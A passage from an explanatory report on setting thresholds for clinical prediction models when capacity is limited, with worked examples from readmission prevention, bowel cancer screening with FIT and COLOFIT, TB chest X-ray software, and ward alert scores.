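The last row shows a relative constraint, which a hospital can ease if it accepts a higher penalty for false positives. In Singh and colleagues' example, staff can convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients, which recovers some of the lost net benefit. Suppose the hospital in the table would convert a bed only for a patient with a risk of at least 50%, so that one false positive in a converted bed cancels out one true positive. If the next two patients each have a risk of 60%, converting two beds adds 1.2 true positives and 0.8 false positives, for a gain of 0.4. The remaining five patients have an average risk of 28%, which is high enough to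 justify using a free intensive care bed but not converting a surgical bed.

The penalty should arguably apply to true positives as well, since the surgical patient loses the bed either way.

A hospital can do this calculation before it uses a model. Singh and colleagues suggest avoiding models where limits would remove most of the benefit, or looking for ways around the limits, as with the converted beds. *Decision Curve Analysis for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Next-Day Transfer* takes a related approach to a model that predicts which patients will leave intensive care the next day. It finds a practical threshold by combining decision curves with a model of the work of recruiting patients for a clinical trial.

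### Preventing readmissions at UCLA

*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) simulated a clinician who tries to prevent emergency readmissions after surgery at a University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) hospital. The simulation used records of 19,331 admissions, 5% of which led to a readmission through the emergency department within 30 days. Each working day, the clinician sees up to eight new patients, choosing the available patients with the highest predicted risk.

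Two of the four models compared are regressions, one with laboratory results and one without, that can score a patient from the day surgery ends. The other two, LACE and HOSPITAL, are existing scores that depend on length of stay, so clinicians can use them only on the day of discharge. The table shows how many of the patients seen were later readmitted.

| | AUC | Mondays only | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
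|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with laboratory results | 0.854 | 258 | 423 | 672 |
| Regression without laboratory results | 0.728 | 155 | 263 | 502 |
| LACE | 0.737 | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | 86 | 173 | 437 |
| Patients seen | | about 850 | about 1,700 | about 4,200 |

LACE has a slightly higher AUC than the regression without laboratory results, but on the Monday schedule the regression identifies 70% more of the patients who will be readmitted. With LACE, a clinician who works only on Mondays can never choose a patient who goes home on a Tuesday. Like AUC, net benefit doesn't account for when a prediction becomes available, so it is similar for the two models. At a 10% threshold, it is 0.53 true positives per 100 patients for the regression and 0.50 for LACE.

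Better ranking matters most when follow-up places are scarce. Adding laboratory results to the regression increases the number of future readmissions found by 66% on the Monday schedule but only 34% on the five-day schedule. If the clinician could see everyone, all four models would do equally well.

Extra working days also bring diminishing returns. With the best model, 30% of the patients seen on Mondays were later readmitted, compared with 20% of the patients added by working Wednesdays too and 10% of those added by working the other three days.

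Mišić and colleagues assumed that clinician visits prevent 10% of the readmissions that would otherwise happen among the patients seen. Over the 28 simulated months, after paying the clinician, the best model would save $302,000 on the Monday schedule and $524,000 on the five-day schedule, compared with $53,000 and $181,000 for HOSPITAL. If the visits prevented only 5% of readmissions, LACE and HOSPITAL would lose money on every schedule.

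Even with the best model, a schedule can save money overall while some of its days lose money. A calculation from the published costs puts the break-even point at about 4.6% of readmissions prevented for the five-day schedule as a whole, but about 8.5% for the three days added to Monday and Wednesday. Mišić and colleagues cite a review of other programmes that found an average reduction of 18%, well above both figures, but UCLA had no such programme, so the effect on its patients was untested. The savings estimates also use national average costs and leave out the cost of setting up the model.

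### Advance care planning at Stanford

*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, by Jung, Kashyap and colleagues at Stanford, examines a model that predicts death within 12 months. Their hospital planned to use it to offer advance care planning, a conversation about what care a patient would want when seriously ill. Based on a palliative care nurse's review of 178 patients' records, 29% were suitable for the conversation, and the model's AUC for identifying them was 0.86. The researchers then simulated 5,000 days on a service that admits an average of 9.4 patients a day.

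Jung and colleagues measured benefit as money saved. They used an earlier trial of palliative care to estimate that the conversation saves $8,472 for a suitable patient and costs $3,324 for anyone else, which implies a threshold probability of 28%. They calculated the most the model could save if every conversation went ahead, then added obstacles to the calculation.

| Obstacle | Share of the best-case benefit achieved |
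|---|---|
| 30% of suitable patients can't have the conversation for non-clinical reasons | just under 75% |
| Staff have time for one suitable patient a day | just under 50% |
| The process takes two days on average | about 75% |
| The process takes four days on average | 62.5% |
| 10% can't have it, three places a day, two days on average | 66% |
| The same, with an outpatient clinic reaching half of those missed | 76% |
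| The same, with an outpatient clinic reaching all of those missed | 90.5% |

An inpatient conversation can take days to arrange because staff have to find a time with the family, and 57% of hospital stays last three days or less. Capacity for an extra inpatient conversation can't help a patient who has already gone home. An outpatient clinic that reached half of the missed patients added more benefit than one more inpatient conversation a day at every starting capacity tested.

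In the simulation, only suitable patients use up places. A real team would also spend time on false positives, so the same number of places would help fewer patients. When Jung and colleagues counted everyone the model would flag, three conversations a day fell far short of the number needed for the greatest benefit.

The results also depend on the nurse's judgement and on spending data from 2002 and 2003, adjusted for inflation. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that these conversations are meant to give patients the care they want, which spending doesn't measure.

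### Highest risk or greatest benefit

The UCLA simulation assumes that a visit reduces every patient's risk of readmission by the same proportion, so in the simulation, seeing the patients at highest risk always prevents the most readmissions. In practice, some high-risk patients may be too ill for a visit to help, while some at moderate risk may have a problem that staff could easily fix.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) compared two rules for allocating 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds among 500 patients in a simulated emergency department. Both rules used risk estimates with an AUC of 0.85. The threshold rule gave places to patients above a fixed risk until the places ran out. The benefit rule gave them to the patients whose risk of deterioration would fall most if they received a place, with more weight for severe conditions. The benefit rule achieved 18% to 25% more total benefit,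 and the difference grew as places became scarcer.

The experiment shows that equally accurate predictions can lead to different results, but its percentages are weak evidence about real hospitals. Ferzana describes it as a conceptual demonstration without clinical realism. The patients are invented, and the score is based on the same quantity that the benefit rule tries to maximise, so that rule was almost certain to do better. The threshold rule, as described, doesn't rank the patients above the threshold, so some of the gain may come from ranking alone. Ranking nearly doubled the number of cases found in the example with 400 places.

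More realistic evidence comes from COLOFIT, the bowel cancer model that builds on the FIT stool test. In *Cost-effectiveness of FIT and a FIT-based model to optimise symptomatic diagnosis*, Thomas, Mandrik and colleagues (2025) simulated COLOFIT's effects in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Patients under 50 lost between 0.6 and 0.85 QALYs when a cancer diagnosis was delayed, while patients over 70 lost less than 0.2. On those figures, a 1% risk of cancer in a younger patient should get as much priority as a risk of at least 3% in an older one.

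COLOFIT ranks patients by risk, which rises with age, so it moves early diagnoses from people under 50 to people over 70. At a threshold of 0.64%, it found 27 more cancers per million patients than FIT did at its usual cut-off, but the patients as a group lost 45 QALYs.

Ranking patients by benefit requires estimates from a trial or an economic model, because old records can't show whether follow-up would have helped. Counting QALYs also tends to give older people lower priority, which is an ethical choice separate from estimating risk. Thomas and colleagues recommend a plan for monitoring people who aren't referred under COLOFIT, especially those under 50, but they don't propose ranking patients by QALYs.

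### The English bowel screening threshold

England also uses FIT to screen people without symptoms. The national programme posts everyone aged 50 to 74 a test kit every two years and offers further investigation, usually a colonoscopy, to people whose result reaches the threshold. When FIT screening began in 2019, the threshold was 120 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool, far above the 10 micrograms that GPs use for patients with symptoms.

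The threshold was high because colonoscopies were in short supply. *Optimizing the design of a repeated fecal immunochemical test bowel cancer screening* (Whyte, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that informed the decision. The researchers compared 60,221 combinations of age range, screening interval and threshold to find the most cost-effective ones at each level of colonoscopy capacity.

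| Screening colonoscopies available per year | Most cost-effective thresholds | Screening interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 127 to 166 | Two years |
| 90,000 | 100 to 129 | Two years |
| Unlimited | 20 | One year |

The first figure was close to capacity at the time. In the model, it was better to use added capacity to lower the starting age to 50 before lowering the threshold. Testing people less often with a lower threshold was less cost-effective than testing them every two years. In 2018, the UK National Screening Committee recommended starting at a manageable threshold and reducing it over time, to 20 if possible. The model included no threshold below 20, so an even lower one might be better.

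England is lowering its threshold from 120 to 80 in stages by March 2028, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026). Scotland and Wales already use 80, while Northern Ireland uses 120. In 2023, 1.8% of people who completed a test in England had a result of at least 120, 2.5% had at least 80 and 7.0% had at least 20. Lowering the threshold to 20 would therefore lead to almost four times as many referrals as a threshold of 120.

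*Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)* (Whyte and Sun, 2025), written for the government, forecasts that lowering the FIT threshold to 80 would produce 36% more positive results a year and find 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps, growths that could become cancer. The extra investigations would cause about 31 more bowel perforations and 18 more bleeds.

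At 120, the forecast is one cancer for every 16 people referred. The step to 80 would add 37,015 referrals, or 56 for each extra cancer, which is a marginal PPV of 1.8%. About a quarter of the people referred don't attend, so staff would examine about 43 people for each extra cancer. Including high-risk polyps, about one in 14 extra referrals would find something important. The results tables also allow the same calculation for each smaller step:

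| Change in threshold | Extra people referred | Extra cancers found | Extra referrals per extra cancer | Extra high-risk polyps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 to 100 | 15,542 | 332 | 47 | 512 |
| 100 to 80 | 21,473 | 331 | 65 | 1,505 |
| 80 to 60 | 32,684 | 331 | 99 | 1,506 |
| 60 to 40 | 60,402 | 3,477 | 17 | 10,119 |
| 40 to 20 | 161,015 | 1,325 | 122 | 7,228 |

The estimated yield from lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 must be too high. It is nearly the same as the yield at the original threshold, but people with less blood in their stool should be less likely to have cancer. The programme investigates only people above its threshold, so Whyte and Sun had to estimate the yield below 120 from an earlier pilot. That pilot found just 73 cancers at a threshold of 20, and by chance 21 of them were in people with results between 40 and 60.

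The forecast of 663 extra cancers relies on even fewer cases. The pilot data included 44 cancers at a threshold of 60, 40 at 100 and 36 at 150. Whyte and Sun interpolated to get 42 at 80 and 38 at 120, so the forecast scales up a difference of four cancers. Chance variation in the eight cancers between 60 and 150 is enough on its own that the true figure could plausibly be half or twice the forecast. The forecast of 36% more positive results is much more certain because it comes from millions of actual test results.

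NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* reports that eight early adopters of the lower threshold found more than 60 additional cancers and nearly 500 high-risk polyps. It doesn't give the number of extra colonoscopies, so the yield per referral is unknown. The services found about eight high-risk polyps for each cancer, compared with three in the forecast. The forecast for cancers may be too high, or the definitions of a high-risk polyp may differ.

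Screening also prevents cancers over the long term, because doctors can remove polyps during a colonoscopy. Whyte and Sun used a separate simulation to estimate what would happen each year once everyone had received invitations from the age of 50.

| Threshold | Bowel cancers diagnosed per year | Bowel cancer deaths per year | Cancers found by screening | PPV for cancer among people examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
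| 120 | 39,004 | 15,663 | 3,686 | 4.0% |
| 80 | 37,162 | 14,796 | 3,825 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 30,698 | 11,956 | 3,709 | 1.2% |

Screening at a threshold of 20 instead of 120 would find hardly any more cancers, and its PPV for cancer would be less than a third as high. But it would result in 3,706 fewer deaths a year, mostly because fewer people would develop cancer. A service that chose its threshold by PPV for cancer would therefore reject the one that saves the most lives.

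These long-term forecasts are less certain than the referral counts. They depend on the same small pilot and on old rules for repeat colonoscopies after polyp removal. For screening at 120 from age 60, the model predicted about 32,000 of these repeat procedures a year, five times as many as the programme performed in 2023.

NHS England also says the move to 80 will save £32 million a year. That matches the reduction in cancer treatment costs in Whyte and Sun's results, before subtracting the cost of the extra colonoscopies.

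### COLOFIT's cost-effectiveness

The same colonoscopy services also investigate patients with symptoms. Thomas and colleagues simulated replacing FIT at a threshold of 10 micrograms with COLOFIT at a threshold of 0.64%. For every million patients, the change would avoid 12,505 urgent referrals and save £6.6 million. It would also lose some QALYs, which the model values at £20,000 each. Subtracting their value leaves a net gain of £5.7 million, or less than £6 per patient. COLOFIT has a 98% probability of being the more cost-effective option.

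That small gain assumes that only 9% of patients would need an extra blood test, as in Nottingham. If everyone needed one, the advantage over FIT would disappear.

Changing the threshold makes a much bigger difference than replacing FIT with COLOFIT. These are results per million patients, with costs and QALYs relative to referring everyone:

| COLOFIT threshold | Urgent referrals | Cancers diagnosed by urgent referral | Costs saved | QALYs lost |
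|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64% | 189,923 | 10,584 | £475 million | 470 |
| 1% | 157,275 | 10,320 | £494 million | 561 |
| 2% | 116,519 | 9,742 | £518 million | 755 |
| 3% | 93,373 | 9,176 | £532 million | 932 |

Raising the threshold from 0.64% to 3% would halve the number of referrals and save another £57 million, but it would also lose 462 QALYs and lead to about 31 more deaths from bowel cancer. The saving is about £123,000 for each QALY lost, so the change is cost-effective in the model. Cost-effectiveness peaks at a threshold of 10%, although nobody has validated COLOFIT above 3%.

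The best threshold depends heavily on the assumptions about patients who are not referred. In the main analysis, a cancer missed at first is found after an average of three months. If the delay is six months and the cancers also grow faster, the best threshold falls to about 2%. If the model also includes the benefit of finding polyps early, the best policy is to refer everyone. Thomas and colleagues had little data on how well COLOFIT detects polyps or other bowel diseases, so their main analysis excludes the benefits of finding them.

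The simulation includes the cost of colonoscopies, but it assumes that every urgent referral leads to an immediate investigation, however many patients GPs refer. In reality, a lower threshold would lengthen the wait for everyone, so the model probably underestimates the harm of referring more people. Thomas and colleagues suggest that using COLOFIT or a higher threshold could free up colonoscopy capacity for screening.

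In a rough comparison of the two Sheffield models, lowering COLOFIT's threshold from 1% to 0.64% would require about 124 extra referrals for each extra cancer diagnosed urgently, compared with 56 for lowering the screening threshold from 120 to 80. Moving colonoscopies from patients with a COLOFIT risk between 0.64% and 1% to people with screening results between 80 and 120 would therefore find more cancers, even if the true screening yield were somewhat lower than forecast. It would also find more polyps. But the patients who lost their colonoscopies would have symptoms, and some might have another bowel disease that neither figure includes.

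Whyte and Sun recommend comparing such options by net monetary benefit per extra colonoscopy, which would count QALYs and costs as well as cancers. The comparison would have to account for how long a missed cancer would go undiagnosed in each group. A patient with symptoms may get a diagnosis within months, while someone with a negative screening result won't receive another kit for two years.

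## Thresholds and referral counts in systems in use

A service that uses a model can count how many people a threshold flags and how many of them have the disease, whereas a simulation relies on assumptions about both. The service can then move the threshold if the workload is too high or the yield too low. Tuberculosis programmes do this with software that reads chest X-rays.

### Why tuberculosis software needs a local threshold

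Programmes that look for tuberculosis (TB) in the community often X-ray everyone who attends, then ask people with a suspicious X-ray for a sputum sample. A laboratory usually tests the sample with Xpert, a rapid molecular test. Where radiologists are scarce, computer-aided detection (CAD) software can read the X-rays instead. It gives each image a score from 0 to 100, or from 0 to 1, and people who score at or above the threshold have the sputum test.

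WHO (2025) says in its tuberculosis guidelines that computer-aided detection (CAD) may replace human readers for people aged 15 and over, both in screening and in triage. The recommendation is conditional, so programmes don't have to follow it. Six products met WHO's performance standards in 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), and anyone who screens positive still needs a confirmatory test before treatment. *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening*, a survey of national programmes, found that 14 of the 42 countries that screen with chest X-rays reported using CAD.

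Approved products don't come with a threshold that works everywhere. The Stop TB Partnership's practical guide, *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, explains that developers build each product differently and that a score isn't proportional to the chance of disease. In data from Bangladesh, one product, CAD4TB, found 85% of cases at a threshold of 0.70, while another, InferRead, did so at 0.45. At those thresholds, CAD4TB would have spared 70% of people the sputum test, and InferRead 61%.

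Even an update can change what a score means. The Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training module, compares two versions of CAD4TB:

| Threshold | Version 6: sensitivity | Version 6: tests saved | Version 7: sensitivity | Version 7: tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 30% | 90% | 52% |
| 60 | 92% | 43% | 88% | 55% |
| 70 | 80% | 55% | 85% | 59% |

A programme that updated to version 7 and left the threshold at 50 would go from missing 3% of cases to missing 10%, even though version 7 is the better product. The only warning would be a sudden drop in referrals.

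The right threshold also depends on who is being screened. HIV can change how TB looks on an X-ray, and silicosis or an old TB infection can leave marks that resemble active disease. A threshold that suits a young population may therefore flag too many people in an older one.

### Four ways to choose a threshold

The Stop TB Partnership's guide describes four strategies for setting a threshold, each needing more data and skill than the last. In the simplest, "set and forget", the programme takes a threshold from the manufacturer, a published study or its own past experience and keeps it throughout. This works if the people screened resemble the people the threshold was based on, which is unlikely, and the guide doesn't generally recommend it.

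With reactive adjustment, the programme starts from the same kind of borrowed threshold and adjusts it according to test results. Staff still test some people who score below the threshold, for example because they have symptoms. If many of them have TB, the programme lowers the threshold by 0.05 to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. If too few of the tests come back positive, the programme raises it. According to the training module, only the manufacturer can change the setting in the software, so the programme has to ask the company to make each adjustment.

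The third strategy, iterative calibration, comes from Google and the Stop TB Partnership. The programme first sets a target, such as a sensitivity or a share of tests saved. It then tests a sample of people, adjusts the threshold, and repeats this with each new sample added to the data until it reaches the target. This requires someone on the team with substantial statistical skills. If the target is a sensitivity, the sample should also include people with low scores; the Manila and Uganda studies below show why.

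A TB programme can run a full calibration study to set its threshold before relying on the software. WHO's research programme on tropical diseases has published a toolkit for such studies, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. In the cross-sectional version, every participant has both an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever the software's score. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, researchers need 138 confirmed cases. If 500 in every 100,000 people have TB, they must screen 27,600 people to find that many. At 200 in 100,000, they must screen 69,000.

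A case-control study needs only 276 people, half with TB and half without, so it is much cheaper. But it can give the wrong threshold if the cases come from a TB clinic, where patients are sicker than the people a mobile X-ray unit would find.

### Raising the threshold in Manila

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, began screening for TB in May 2022 in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila where a third of the population lives in extreme poverty. About three times a week, staff drove a truck with a digital X-ray machine to a neighbourhood there and screened people who came forward. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team introduced version 7 of CAD4TB and changed its threshold twice in a year. The team's method is closest to reactive adjustment, although they took the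 first threshold from local X-rays.

Before the software arrived, on-site radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through CAD4TB, and the 224th highest score was 27.03. A threshold of about 27 would therefore produce the same number of referrals, which the team hoped would make staff more willing to accept the software. Matching the number of referrals doesn't guarantee the same sensitivity, because the software and the radiologists could pick different people. As a precaution, the team started with a lower threshold of 25.

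The laboratory could take 30 CAD referrals a day and the truck screened up to 87 people, so the team could refer at most about 35% of them. More referrals would have delayed results, and many people in Tondo move often for work and might have left before theirs arrived. In the first two weeks, 33 of 88 people (37.5%) scored 25 or more, but only 29 (33%) scored 28 or more, so the team raised the threshold to 28.

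That decision was based on data from only 88 people, so the true referral rate at a threshold of 25 could plausibly have been anywhere from 28% to 48%. Over the following months, the team screened 7,994 people at a threshold of 28 and referred 32.6% of them, just under the limit.

The limit therefore didn't force the second increase. MSF had also paid for an extra Xpert machine and a technician, and later for another of each. After nearly eight months, the team found that only 1.5% of tests on people scoring 28 to 31 were positive, compared with 3.5% for scores of 32 to 35. In July 2023 it raised the threshold to 32.

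The best evidence for that choice comes from applying different thresholds to the same group of people, all of whom had scored at least 28 and given a sample. The last column, calculated from the published counts, compares each threshold with the one above it.

| Threshold | Tests | Cases found | Share of tests positive | Extra tests per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 39% | |
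| 50 | 854 | 291 | 34% | 6 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 25% | 17 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 18% | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 15% | 57 |

Moving from 28 to 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed 7 of the 340 cases, or 2%. A threshold of 60, which Carnimeo and colleagues give as the manufacturer's recommendation, would have saved 1,579 tests and missed 88 cases, or 26%. Their discussion puts the loss at 15.5%, but that figure covers only the step from 50 to 60. (The number of cases at 50 comes from the published count of missed cases, since the paper's own entry, 29, is a misprint.)

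The team never stated a threshold probability, but its choice implies that the lowest risk it considered worth a test was somewhere between 1.7% and 3.4%. It gave up the tests for scores of 28 to 31, which found one case in 57, and kept tests that found one in 30. A different table in the paper reports 473 tests for scores of 28 to 31 instead of 402, which would lower the yield of the tests it gave up to one case in 68.

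Whether that was the right place to stop depends partly on what happens to the seven people. Staff told interviewers that missing some cases was unavoidable and that symptoms would eventually bring these people back. Their return is less certain in Tondo than elsewhere because people move away, and someone with untreated TB can infect others in the meantime. However, the city's laboratory also served dozens of health centres, whose patients could benefit from faster results.

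Staff didn't always trust the software. One rated their confidence at 70 out of 100 because it had passed X-rays that looked abnormal to them, and another was glad that a radiologist could overrule it. Carnimeo and colleagues report that confidence grew as the team shared its results and people saw that they could change the threshold. Carnimeo's companion study, *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, reports that staff also credited the software with increasing the number of people they could screen, while community members had mixed views about how reliable it was.

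### Did the higher threshold cause the change?

The programme's monthly work changed in the expected direction after July 2023:

| | Threshold 28 | Threshold 32 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 7,994 | 5,658 |
| Referred by CAD score | 32.6% | 24.7% |
| Tests positive | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| Cases found per 100 people screened | 4.9 | 4.2 |

On a day with 87 people, 24.7% means about 21 referrals, well below the laboratory's original limit of 30.

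The yield fell by more than the higher threshold would explain. Losing 7 cases in 340 would lower it from 4.9 to 4.8 per 100, but it fell to 4.2, a shortfall of about 33 cases among 5,658 people. Chance could explain a gap of this size, but the referral rate suggests another cause. Based on the earlier group's scores, raising the threshold to 32 should have cut referrals to about 27%, but they fell to 24.7%. The people who came after July apparently had healthier lungs to begin with, perhaps because the truck visited different neighbourhoods or because earlier visits had already found many of the cases.

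The study had no comparison group that kept the old threshold, so it can't separate these effects. The new threshold probably increased the share of positive tests by more than the observed rise, because applying it to the earlier group would have raised that share from 15.3% to 18.3%.

Some of the published totals are also wrong. The rows for the three thresholds add up to 13,740 people screened and 4,037 referred, but the printed totals are 14,739 and 4,078. The printed totals for tests (3,994) and cases (633) match the rows. The overall yield is 4.3% using the printed number screened and 4.6% using the sum of the rows, so the figures for each threshold are safer to use.

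### The people nobody tested

Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. In a single group of people, sensitivity can't rise when the threshold does. Both figures are also almost certainly too high, because the programme tested people below the threshold only if they had symptoms or a clinician was worried. The calculation therefore left out anyone else with TB and a low score, since they were not diagnosed.

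Test results just below the threshold suggest that the programme missed some people with TB. Of 53 people with scores from 24 to 27 who were tested, one was positive, about the same share as for scores of 28 to 31. While the threshold was 28, the software scored 5,386 people below it. If 1% of them had TB, the programme missed about 54 cases and its sensitivity was about 88%.

A much larger study in Uganda shows how much can depend on this guess. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people with another product, qXR, and lowered the threshold for a sputum test in steps from 0.5 to 0.1. Even then, 83% of people scored too low for a test. The researchers had to assume how many of them would have been positive:

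| Assumed share positive among people scoring below 0.1 | AUC | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Sensitivity at 0.1 | Specificity at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 79% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.3% | 0.83 | 66% | 75% | 95% |

Assuming two more cases per thousand untested people lowers the software's AUC from excellent to fairly ordinary. Sung and colleagues prefer the lower figure, which fits data from a Ugandan study that tested everyone. The higher figure is the estimated national prevalence, which should be too high for people with nearly normal X-rays. A study that ignored possible cases among untested people would report an even higher sensitivity than the one in the first row.

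This problem doesn't affect PPV, which counts only people above the threshold. It also doesn't affect the number of extra tests per extra case in Manila, as long as both thresholds being compared are at or above the one the programme was using. The team's data could therefore support raising the threshold from 28 to 32, but couldn't show whether 28 had been low enough. A programme could find that out by testing a random sample of the people it would normally send home.

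### How far a threshold transfers

Studies of CAD4TB version 7 alone have arrived at very different thresholds. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 501 people with TB and 938 without, from five community screening studies in South Africa. Finding 90% of the cases required lowering the threshold to 5, where specificity was only 45%. A programme using that threshold would refer more than half of the people without TB, far more than the Manila laboratory could have handled. The paper gives the developer's threshold as 50, not 60, so the default is also unclear.

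The threshold is low partly because of the study population. The AUC was 0.76 in people with HIV and 0.85 in people without it. The software also did worse in people without symptoms. A community programme most needs to find the cases in this group, because people without symptoms have no reason to see a doctor.

Scott and colleagues also estimated that giving everyone an Xpert test would cost $4,698 for each person found and started on treatment, while using CAD first would cost $2,207 to $3,745. But using CAD first would find only 40% to 59% of cases, while testing everyone would find 65%. If the most expensive CAD option is the one that finds 59%, the extra cases found by testing everyone cost roughly $14,000 each, about three times the average cost when everyone is tested.

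*Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* covers patients with advanced HIV disease in Maputo, Mozambique. The manufacturer's default threshold of 0.5 missed 58 of 116 TB cases. The PPV was 85%, partly because nearly half of these patients had TB. For patients this ill, missing half the cases is much more serious than doing a few unnecessary tests.

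*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* ran 12 products on the same South African X-rays, from 258 people with TB and 516 without, and found that thresholds differed notably between products and between versions of one product. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026), the widest recent comparison across countries, tested seven products on 3,901 people in seven countries who had gone to a clinic after coughing for at least two weeks. With each product set to find 90% of cases, specificity ranged from 31% to 74%, and three of the seven reached WHO's 70% minimum for triage.

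Results also varied between countries and groups of patients. Separate thresholds reduced the differences, but not enough for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or people who had had TB before. A new threshold can correct for scores that are too high or too low across a group, but it can't separate active disease from old scars if the software gives both similar scores.

Within one country, the gain from separate thresholds by age and sex can be small. Sung and colleagues calculated the score at which 2% of tests would be positive, equivalent to 50 tests per case, for four groups in Uganda. It was 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. An older woman needs a much higher score than a young man to have the same risk, so a single threshold would send many older women for tests with little chance of finding TB. Yet for the same number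 of false positives, using four thresholds instead of one raised sensitivity only from 75% to 77%. That gain may not justify running four thresholds in a small programme.

### Alerts in a children's intensive care unit

The Manila team's referral count was fairly easy to manage because each person had one X-ray and the laboratory knew how many samples it could process. Hospital alerts are harder to manage because they recur in the same patients and staff attention has no fixed daily limit. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, measured the alert load directly at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

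P-WIN is a machine-learning model that estimates every 30 minutes whether a child in intensive care is about to deteriorate critically, for example by needing resuscitation or an unplanned breathing tube. Researchers ran it on live data for 90 days in early 2026 without showing the alerts to staff. After each alert, the system issued no more alerts for that patient for 12 hours. The researchers compared P-WIN with the PICU Warning Tool, an existing set of automated rules, and with twice-daily huddles, where staff name the patients they are worried about.

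| | P-WIN | PICU Warning Tool | Huddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events detected 1 to 24 hours ahead | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| PPV per admission | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| PPV per alert | 4% | 3% | 10% |
| Alerts per patient-day | 0.21 | 0.12 | Not reported |

The three methods look equally precise when counted by admission. But staff would experience them alert by alert, and P-WIN would raise about 25 alerts for each correct one, while the huddles would raise about 10. As with the Epic Sepsis Model, the apparent workload changes several-fold depending on the unit counted. The huddles may also perform better than these figures suggest, because staff were naming children at risk of a wider range of problems than the study counted.

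More frequent alerts explain only part of P-WIN's advantage over the rules. When the researchers raised its threshold until it produced as many alerts as the PICU Warning Tool, it still detected 61% of events. At the chosen threshold, it detected about 12 more of the study's 99 events but produced about 75% more alerts per patient-day.

The researchers calculated an alert rate for each admission and then averaged the rates, so a two-day stay counts as much as a two-month one. Multiplying the average, 0.21, by the unit's 96 or so patients will therefore give the wrong daily total if children who stay for months have more or fewer alerts per day than the rest. Dividing all alerts by all patient-days would have given a figure the unit could use for staffing.

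The team chose the threshold to detect 80% of events in data from 2021 and 2022, when it produced 0.20 alerts per patient-day and a PPV per admission of 11%. It still worked well on live data four years later, with somewhat lower sensitivity and almost the same workload. However, the team had built the model at this hospital, and the TB studies give little reason to expect the same threshold to work at another one.

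Tweedy and colleagues accept that a PPV of 4% may be too low for alerts that interrupt staff. They suggest showing moderate risks on a screen or raising them at huddles, and sending active notifications only for the patients at highest risk. They haven't yet tested this.

### Two warning scores on geriatric wards

*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* compares two points-based scores that nurses can calculate from routine readings. NEWS is the standard British score. GEWS is a version for frail older patients, with different cut-offs for vital signs and pain added as an item. The researchers calculated both scores afterwards from the records of 511 patients in three Belgian hospitals, so neither score affected care.

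GEWS had the higher AUC, 0.80 compared with 0.73. The table shows the effect on the wards. "Any 3" means that a single very abnormal reading also triggers an alert, and the last column is calculated for a 24-bed ward.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | Alerts per 100 patient-days | Alerts per day on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS 5 or any 3 | 36% | 26% | 17.1 | 4.1 |
| GEWS 4 or any 3 | 52% | 25% | 25.0 | 6.0 |
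| GEWS 5 or any 3 | 40% | 32% | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| NEWS 5 | 30% | 37% | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| GEWS 5 | 36% | 50% | 8.9 | 2.1 |

Before the study, the researchers had planned to use GEWS with an alert at a total score of 4 or a score of 3 on any single reading. GEWS ranked patients better than NEWS, but at that threshold it raised almost 50% more alerts with the same PPV. The researchers then looked at a threshold of 5 and recommended GEWS 5 without the single-reading trigger. It beats NEWS 5 on every measure in the table, but they chose it after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new patients.

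The planned threshold may also have been better than the paper suggests. Compared with GEWS 5 or any 3, it adds 10 alerts per 100 patient-days, of which about 1.5 are correct, so nurses would make about seven extra checks for each extra correct alert. The paper reports nearly 25% more alarms, but the increase calculated from its counts is 67%. It does suggest that a ward with more nurses could reasonably choose the planned threshold.

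The geriatric study's PPVs of up to 50% can't be compared directly with P-WIN's 4%, because the two studies counted different events. Of the 348 events on the geriatric wards, 91% were urgent treatments such as oxygen, antibiotics or fluids, which older patients often need. The geriatric study also left out readings taken 12 to 24 hours before an event and many taken after one, although nurses would still have to respond to alerts at those times.

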